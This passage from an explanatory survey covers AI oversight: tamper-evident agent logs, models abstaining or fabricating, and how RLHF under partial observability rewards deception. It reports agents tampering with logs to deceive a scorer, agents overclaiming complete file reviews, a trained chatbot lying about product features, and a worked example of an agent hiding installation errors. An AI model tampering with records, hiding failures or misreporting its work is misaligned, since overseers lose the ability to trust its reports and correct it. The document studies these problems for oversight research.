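- **Mechanistic localisability:** researchers can trace the behaviour to a compact part of the model.

One proposal is to attach a "licensing statement" to each claim. The statement names the property the claim is about and what the researchers had access to: the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning, a processed summary, or an explanation written for users. It also labels each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is "not licensed" if any link it depends on is unsupported. It is "conditionally licensed" if none of those links is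 unsupported but at least one is assumed.

In one study, a panel of three AI judges assessed a model's analyses of possible software vulnerabilities. The judges had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label only 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. This looks like a gap in the judges' capability, because an independent human expert given the same material agreed with the human labels more closely than the AI judges.

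In the other study, researchers told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether this had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases, but a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well. Seven attempts to find a compact cause inside the model failed. Li and colleagues base an example statement about a university's tutoring assistant on this study. The statement permits using the monitor to flag similar cases, but it does not permit showing students the model's reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer.

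That example lists the model's reasoning and final answers as the material examined, but omits that the monitor also had the correct answer to each question. A university whose monitor lacked those answers couldn't expect the same performance. Licensing statements are still a proposal, and this one example does not show whether they would improve oversight.

### Who writes and controls the records

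An agent's harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, usually writes the agent's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one so that later changes are detectable. Dai and colleagues added one to a harness, then made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the harness had written the false record from the start.

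Reading the record carefully was not a reliable substitute for checking an independent source. One AI reader caught 49% of altered records but flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Another caught 85% but flagged 42% of unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of altered records.

A second log, which the harness could not edit, worked much better. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. In runs where the researchers had fixed the comparison rules beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted, which was that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

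The second log also has to capture the right events. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The log of model messages then contained the same false result, but the log of programs had recorded the failure and exposed the change in all 11 relevant runs. These experiments were controlled and used tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works in ordinary deployments.

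Agents' summaries of their own work are an even weaker source. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked their reports against transcripts of their actions. The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. An accurate summary can also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' reports in real coding sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven.

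An independent auditor also needs access to the records. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over six days, and OpenAI redacted parts of their report. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reported that agents had also tried to tamper with logs to deceive a scoring system. According to The Decoder, METR says thorough investigations need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

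### When the needed record was never made

Specifying a record in advance doesn't guarantee that the system will save it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. The service saves each decision to a hash chain before answering, and returns an error if the save fails. An agent on the strict setting doesn't make the call if it receives that error.

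Shaw deliberately caused crashes, network failures and other faults in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision the service returned was in the chain. In a separate comparison, the database confirmed each save before the data reached the disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that the service had already returned. Every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries only makes a chain shorter.

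Even the reliable version recorded only decisions. In the main runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client and another 4,548 arrived after its deadline, so an entry marked "allowed" doesn't establish that the agent carried out the action. Shaw tested one system on one laptop, where a single customer could typically make about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long.

A missing field can matter as much as a missing entry. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the log cannot establish whether the agent complied, however many more events it records without that field.

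When logs are missing, an auditor can recover some information from hidden statistical signals in the agents' text that help identify which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, this method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, but agent-level attribution was only 22–24% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Someone must set up the signals before the agents write anything, and even perfect attribution would not show whether a person had approved an email.

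## When the AI itself lacks the facts

When the record that would settle a claim is missing, the AI may know no more than the overseer. The honest answer is then "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention. Training a model to abstain at the right times is difficult, partly because whoever rewards its answers may not be able to tell a well-founded answer from an invented one.

### A study that may not exist

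*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking a model what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists, and abstain if neither the study nor the researcher exists.

Write π(r | q) for the probability that the model gives response r to question q. The state of the world doesn't appear in this expression, so the model behaves the same way in both worlds. Mason and Anand call a model "epistemically honest", with margin ε, if it meets two conditions. When the question has an answer, the model must give it with probability at least 1 − ε, and when there is none, it must abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. To be honest in both worlds, it would need

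π(correct answer | q) + π(abstain | q) ≥ 2(1 − ε).

If ε is less than 0.5, the right-hand side is greater than 1, but the probabilities of two different responses cannot add up to more than 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and abstain at least 90% of the time.

The proof assumes the model is identical in both worlds. But a model trained in the world where the study exists might have read it, and could behave differently from a model trained in the other world. The theorem is therefore most relevant to facts that left no trace in the training data, such as private records and recent events.

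The definition of honesty is also very demanding. A model that has never heard of the study, and says so in both worlds, misleads no one, but it still fails because the definition requires it to give the study's conclusion in one of those worlds. The theorem shows that a model cannot supply facts it has no information about, not that it must make them up.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can change the result, because the system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. If the documents differ between the two worlds, the model's response can differ too. Mason and Anand say at one point that the theorem still holds with retrieval as long as the user sees only text. That seems to be a mistake, since what the user sees plays no part in the proof, and they later accept that a model with documents could behave correctly in both worlds.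 Still, if a search finds nothing by Dr. Yamamoto, the collection may just be incomplete.

### Rewards when checking costs too much

A model with the right documents still has to learn when to rely on them. The second theorem concerns an overseer with a limited budget for checking. The overseer always sees the question and the response, and it also sees the result of a check if the check fits within that budget.

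Suppose the model writes a plausible account of Dr. Yamamoto's findings that is impractical to check in either world. The overseer then sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, although the account may be true in one and must be false in the other. Mason and Anand argue that training therefore changes the model in the same way in both, so it cannot learn to give this account in one world and abstain in the other. They add that supervisors who cannot find out the truth tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which would encourage fabrication.

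The argument no longer applies if the overseer has the resources to run a check in even one of the two worlds, perhaps by looking the paper up in a database. Adding more judges makes no difference if each sees only the previous judge's verdict, but a later judge who returns to the original evidence could help.

The proof also does not fully support the theorem's conclusion. Using Lean, a program that checks proofs, Mason and Anand verified only that the two training updates are identical if updates depend solely on what the overseer observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an update also depends on what the model read, and the model may have read different documents in the two worlds.

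An overseer could also reward abstention on questions that are easy to check and hope that the habit carries over to questions that are hard to check. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the first step by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training on questions with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The habit may not carry over to questions that nobody can check, a kind of transfer that Christiano regards as uncertain.

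### Stated confidence and token entropy

An overseer who cannot check every answer might ask the model how confident it is. Mason and Anand tried this with models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) and measured the results by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen fabrication, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models were usually more confident in their fabrications than in their accurate answers.

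A ranking that is reliably wrong is still informative, because an overseer can reverse it. Trusting the less confident answers more would give an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72. Response length alone gave an AUC of 0.63, because fabrications tended to be wordier. The second theorem concerns answers that look identical to the overseer, and these results suggest that many fabrications don't look identical to accurate answers. Relying on a reversed ranking would be risky, though, because the next model might not share the pattern.

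Mason and Anand recommend a signal from inside the model instead. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when the probability is spread over many.

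They tested the signal on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model answered 200 questions. Of the 100 with known answers, 80 were about ordinary facts and 20 were about facts that sound implausible, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other 100 had no available answer and were split equally among fictional people or papers, fictional historical events, invented citations, and matters that were private, impossible or in the future.

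With the results from all four models pooled, per-token entropy had an AUC of 0.757, meaning it correctly ranked a randomly chosen answerable question and a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 76% of the time. This AUC doesn't measure how well entropy separates right responses from wrong ones, because a model can get an answerable question wrong or rightly decline an unanswerable one.

A more practical test used entropy to choose which responses to check. Without checking, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% ranked most suspicious by entropy raised this to 90.2%, while choosing the 30% by response length raised it to 87.6%. Checking a random 30% would give about 83% if every check corrected any error it found, so response length alone provided most of entropy's improvement over random checking.

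The entropy signal reverses for citations. Models can produce an invented reference in a familiar format with little uncertainty, but a real one requires specific details, so the invented citations had lower entropy. Looking up the source works better for citations, and adding this step raised the final figure from 90.2% to 91.8%. For other questions, the signal's direction is unclear because one of Mason and Anand's captions associates fabrication with high entropy and another with low entropy. Their explanation of the citation reversal makes sense only if fabrications usually have higher entropy, but anyone using the signal should confirm this on their own model.

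Entropy may also become less useful as models improve. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may write those words with very low entropy, just as it would write a well-known fact. An overseer can also calculate entropy only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities, and many providers no longer do.

### Do models admit that they cannot answer?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess because training and most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Experiments on unanswerable questions give some idea of how strong this tendency is.

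Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They created some of these by deleting the information needed to solve a mathematics or science problem. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, even though they often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models could register internally that a problem had no solution without saying so.

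Those models are now old, and some newer ones are much more willing to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had models answer 6,000 difficult factual questions without documents or tools, and told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists two Gemini 4 models at 4% on a more recent version of the test.

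A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. The most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers correct. An overseer also needs to know whether a model abstains for the right reason.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong answer, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. The table gives abstention rates for four of the eight models.

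| Model | Correct answer available | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as an error when the correct answer is available. This seems harsh, because the models had not been given the papers and were right to abstain when they didn't know a finding. A model that didn't know the finding also couldn't notice that it had been removed from the options. Missing knowledge may therefore partly explain why the average increase was so small, though it doesn't excuse the models that nearly always picked an answer.

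The closest experiment to the Yamamoto example uses the video game Minecraft. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a document collection from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, then wrote 300 questions about features documented only later. One asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages listed only other materials, so the model had no way to tell whether copper armour existed.

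One model said that the documents did not contain the answer. Another replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. The correct number is 4. Thakur and colleagues call the second response a premise denial and do not count it as a correct abstention, because an item missing from old documents may still exist.

The experiment covered 27 models in 40 configurations. Without documents, the models abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. One search of the older wiki raised this to 56.4%, even though the wiki did not contain the answers. Letting a model request up to two more searches reduced the abstention rate to 46.4%, while accuracy on a separate set of answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model abstained after the first search, then found a passage about a different creature and used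 it to answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more text from the effect of asking the model whether it had enough.

Training models to abstain also made them leave answerable questions unanswered. One small model's rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

### Testing whether the documents are sufficient

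An overseer who doesn't know the answer to a question can still ask whether a set of documents contains enough information to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient if they support some plausible and definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a document that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

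Unlike admissibility, this standard applies only to the documents in hand. Documents can meet it even if they are wrong. A report stating that last night's restore succeeded is sufficient to answer whether it did, even if somebody forged the report.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the documents in 115 question-and-document combinations were sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same material, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. The researchers then used Gemini to study other models, and found that some answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where Gemini had rated the documents insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the missing fact in training, guessed it, or combined the documents with other information it had learned. In other cases, Gemini had wrongly rated the documents insufficient.

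An overseer who rejected every answer with insufficient documents would therefore discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to accept. This raised the share of correct answers among those accepted by 2–10% in some tests. But if the overseer needs the documents to establish the claim, a lucky guess is not enough, and the overseer should consider the sufficiency rating separately from the model's confidence.

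Joren and colleagues also found that documents made models abstain less. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. This does not necessarily contradict the Minecraft result, which covers only questions that the documents could not answer. Joren and colleagues' figures also include questions that the documents did answer, where abstaining less is an improvement.

A fairer test is to ask each question twice, once with sufficient documents and once with key information changed or removed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested 39 model configurations this way in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026). Most were more likely to answer without enough information than to abstain when they had enough. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of questions that Qwen3.6-27B answered with insufficient documents from 27.9% to 56.6%, and lowered the share it declined with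 sufficient documents from 6.4% to 2.1%. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, reasoning lowered the share answered with insufficient documents from 32.1% to 17.3%.

When Zhang and colleagues took answerable and unanswerable training examples from different sources, models could learn to recognise the source rather than whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question.

A simpler approach is to judge the documents before the AI writes an answer, so that a persuasive answer cannot influence the verdict. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) first told twelve models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. Their method uses only the question and the documents. It checks whether the documents cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether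 a small language model, given all the passages together, rates them as sufficient.

They tested the method on pairs of document sets, one sufficient to answer a question and one not. For example, a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born needs one passage naming the director and another giving the director's birth date. Replacing the second with a passage about the film's awards keeps the documents relevant but makes them insufficient. The method gave the sufficient documents the higher score in 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 78.4% for a leading model asked directly about sufficiency. Its average on the hardest dataset was only 68.4%, so an overseer should keep checking even after a favourable score.

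Such results depend heavily on how researchers choose the insufficient cases. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. When the unanswerable questions were about the same passage, the same method scored 0.573, barely above chance. An overseer testing a sufficiency checker should therefore use documents that mention the right people and events but omit the necessary fact.

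Correctness requires a separate test. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) first checks whether a judge received all the evidence that human annotators considered sufficient, and only then examines the verdict. This distinguishes a judge who mishandled good evidence from one who never received it. An engineer could do the same with the backup by asking one reviewer, who hasn't seen the agent's report, whether the supplied records could show that a restore succeeded. If they could, a second reviewer would compare the report with the records.

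Either reviewer might not notice that a record was false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, so the passage still appeared to answer the question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises research that found that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

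## What training rewards when the overseer sees only part of the work

An AI that has the relevant facts may still learn to keep them from the overseer if that earns a higher reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this possible because the reward comes from people's opinions of the work. An evaluator compares two attempts at a task and picks the one that seems better. Developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and train the AI to behave in ways the reward model scores highly. Some variants skip the reward model but still train the AI on how the work looked to the evaluator.

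*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which people judged videos of an AI learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the AI received positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

Mason and Anand's result on supervisors with limited budgets concerns responses that look identical to the overseer and so earn the same reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what behaviour such rewards favour under partial observability, where the AI sees the full state of its environment but the evaluator sees only some of it.

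### From the evaluator's beliefs to the reward

A trajectory is the complete sequence of states that an attempt passes through. Its return, G(s), is the total reward that trajectory s deserves by the evaluator's own standards. RLHF theory usually assumes that an evaluator who sees two whole trajectories prefers s to s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better one. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns. With enough comparisons, a training system can therefore work out every return up to a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best.

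Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that each trajectory s′ was the one that produced the log, and judges the attempt by its expected return under that belief. This is the observed return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories s′. The evaluator's choices now depend on differences in G_obs. A training system that wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything will do the same calculation as before and recover G_obs instead of G.

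The system then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average observed return, J_obs, although the evaluator wants the one with the highest average true return, J. Improving the work raises J_obs only if the evaluator sees the improvement, and the AI can also raise J_obs by changing what the evaluator sees.

This derivation assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the evaluator's belief stays fixed while training changes the AI. An ideal reasoner who knew the AI's exact policy would give it the right average score even without seeing any of its work, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but it suggests that evaluators are most vulnerable when their expectations come from an earlier version of the AI.

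### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's errors, E⁺ and E⁻, are the averages of these over the trajectories it produces.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if the evaluator overestimates it more (higher E⁺) and it looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs). The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

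A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy but also a lower J. It gives the evaluator a fairer impression of its work, but the effort this takes makes its overall performance worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour for planning, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much work they did.

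Their main theorem is that a learned policy that is best according to J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best according to J but not J_obs.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging gives, for any policy π,

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Write π_obs for the learned policy and π* for the truly best one. Subtracting the equation for π* from the equation for π_obs and rearranging gives

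[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)].

Both brackets on the right are positive because each policy scores higher than the other on the objective it maximizes, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too. The learned policy shows deceptive inflation if the bracket with E⁺ is positive, and overjustification if the one with E⁻ is.

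The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, and a learned policy can be suboptimal even though it is better than it looks. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator cannot distinguish the best action from a disastrous one, so training favours a mediocre action. The evaluator underestimates the mediocre action too, but still rates it above the best one.

### How suspicious does the evaluator need to be?

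Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a command that discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so these subtract a further r.

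A successful CUDA installation always appears in the log. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let h be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when it sees such a log. The table shows the average returns when the installation succeeds half the time, r is 1 and h is 0.5.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Observed return |
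|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator would be better off if the agent logged its errors, but training favours hiding them. This behaviour is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation here is 1.5.

Only failures matter for finding the point at which hiding stops paying. A failure in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. If the log is silent, the evaluator thinks the return is 1 with probability 1 − h and −4 − r with probability h, which averages to 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore pays as long as

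1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, training stops rewarding the hiding of failures only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a failure was hidden. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance that the installation succeeds.

An evaluator used to agents that stop instead of attempting the installation has little reason to be 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. But if an agent always attempts the installation and hides its errors, a well-informed evaluator would be certain that every silent log hides a failure. Hiding errors therefore works only while the evaluator underestimates how often the agent does it.

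Greater suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect a return of 1. If h is 0.9, stopping has an observed return of −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging the likely failure has a true and observed return of −2.5, so training favours that instead. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, ordinary RLHF doesn't train the agent to stop at any level of suspicion.

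In a second example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. Success adds 5 to the reward, failure subtracts 1, and the detailed log subtracts 1. The installation succeeds half the time.

The best policy is to install NumPy quietly. But if an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the installation quietly succeeded, training favours skipping NumPy and letting the evaluator assume it is there. Below 30%, training favours the detailed log. The evaluator's optimism is enough to make skipping the installation count as deceptive inflation, even though the agent hasn't suppressed any message.

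Lang and colleagues trained small reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices, varying the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. Both examples are toy problems with only a few states, so the results mostly confirm the algebra.

### What feedback leaves open even with the right model of beliefs

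Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. A developer who knew what the evaluator saw and believed could interpret each choice correctly, but still might not be able to tell what the evaluator wants.

Treat B as a matrix that converts a list of returns, one for each trajectory, into a list of expected returns, one for each observation. Let Γ be the matrix that converts rewards for individual states into returns for whole trajectories. The ambiguity theorem says that another return function G̃ fits all the evaluator's choices exactly when

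G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in both the null space of B and the image of Γ. The null space contains every change to the returns that leaves the expected return of every observation the same, so the evaluator's choices cannot reveal it. The image of Γ contains every return function that comes from adding up rewards for states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two spaces the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant.

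The CUDA example is dangerously ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 100 to the reward for success with error messages off, and subtracting 100 from the reward for success with them on, leaves the average unchanged. The evaluator would make the same choices, but an agent trained on the altered rewards would learn to switch off error messages.

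The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Its silent log is also consistent with two trajectories, but other logs show the value of installing Python and then stopping. The evaluator's opinion of the silent log then determines the only remaining unknown, the value of a quiet success.

As with the admissibility test, the limit comes from cases that look the same to the overseer. The admissibility test concerns what happened, but the unknown here is what the evaluator values.

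Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that used the correct belief matrix, in four cases where ordinary RLHF failed.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the correct beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
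| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Detailed log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the beliefs found the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. Only the two NumPy results are the kind that the theorem guarantees. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

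If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred returns. A more serious limitation is that the corrected reward model scores the actual states, so the training system needs a full record of them. The method could therefore help when this record exists but the evaluator has no time to read it.

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the evaluator ask the AI what happened, which would require a way of eliciting its latent knowledge.

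### Modelling beliefs about features

People reading a log don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré replace the belief matrix with a model closer to how people think. They assume that an evaluator cares about a limited number of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. Each trajectory has each feature to some degree, which the evaluator may misjudge. The true return is the sum of the true degrees, each weighted by how much the evaluator values that feature. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but with the degrees the evaluator believes.

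This version covers both an information gap and a capability gap, because an evaluator can form a wrong belief by seeing too little or by misunderstanding what they saw.

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The developer knows to what extent Alice believes each story contains rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, but not how much she likes these features. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations in four unknowns. The only solution is that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. The developer can then predict what she would think of other stories.

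The method fails if the evaluator's beliefs never vary along a dimension that matters. Suppose an evaluator rates four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability. The evaluator believes none of the four has one, so the ratings carry no information about how bad a vulnerability would be. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one does. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem, even though the evaluator is still wrong about the earlier block.

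Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes the observed examples have. Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can also make a model complete. In a small example, an evaluator views a grid from below and can't always tell whether a hand is over a button. The ambiguity disappears if the developer knows that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

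This requires the developer to know which features matter, how strongly each trajectory has them, and what the evaluator believes about them. If a developer could reliably measure how vulnerable any piece of code is, they would already have solved much of the oversight problem.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement by letting the developer use a richer model in place of the true one. This "covering" model must be able to represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the true model can. If it is also complete, the developer can infer the correct returns without knowing the evaluator's exact features. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and often more, so making it richer could make it incomplete.

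Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. They are optimistic because researchers have used sparse autoencoders to translate such representations into features that people can interpret, and the translation is linear, as the theory requires. The covering model would also have to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes about what they see. They present this as a preliminary proposal and leave the experiments to others.

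### Experiments with language models and agents

The closest experiment to the theory, in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features that the simulated customer could not. The customer asked for advice, decided what to buy and rated the conversation. A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. The researchers also calculated the customer's true utility: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, and otherwise a value that was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

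During RLHF training, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but neither did. This behavior fits the definition of deceptive inflation when compared with the chatbot's behavior before training.

The experiment also let the AI tell the evaluator what happened, a possibility that Lang and colleagues leave out of their theory. They assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. In the experiment, the customer's beliefs came largely from the chatbot's statements, which probably made deception easier.

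Liang and colleagues then used a language model to simulate the result of the purchase, and the evaluator gave a rating only after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. True utility now rose during training and ended above zero. The simulation need not be perfectly accurate, but it must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, or the chatbot could gain by distorting the simulation. Even with hindsight, a customer who learns that a television works may never find out that a cheaper one would have met their needs.

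Researchers can also try to reduce deception directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) includes belief misalignment among its measures of deception and fine-tunes models over whole conversations to deceive less. This approach is harder to apply to open-ended work, where nobody has a list of the beliefs to measure.

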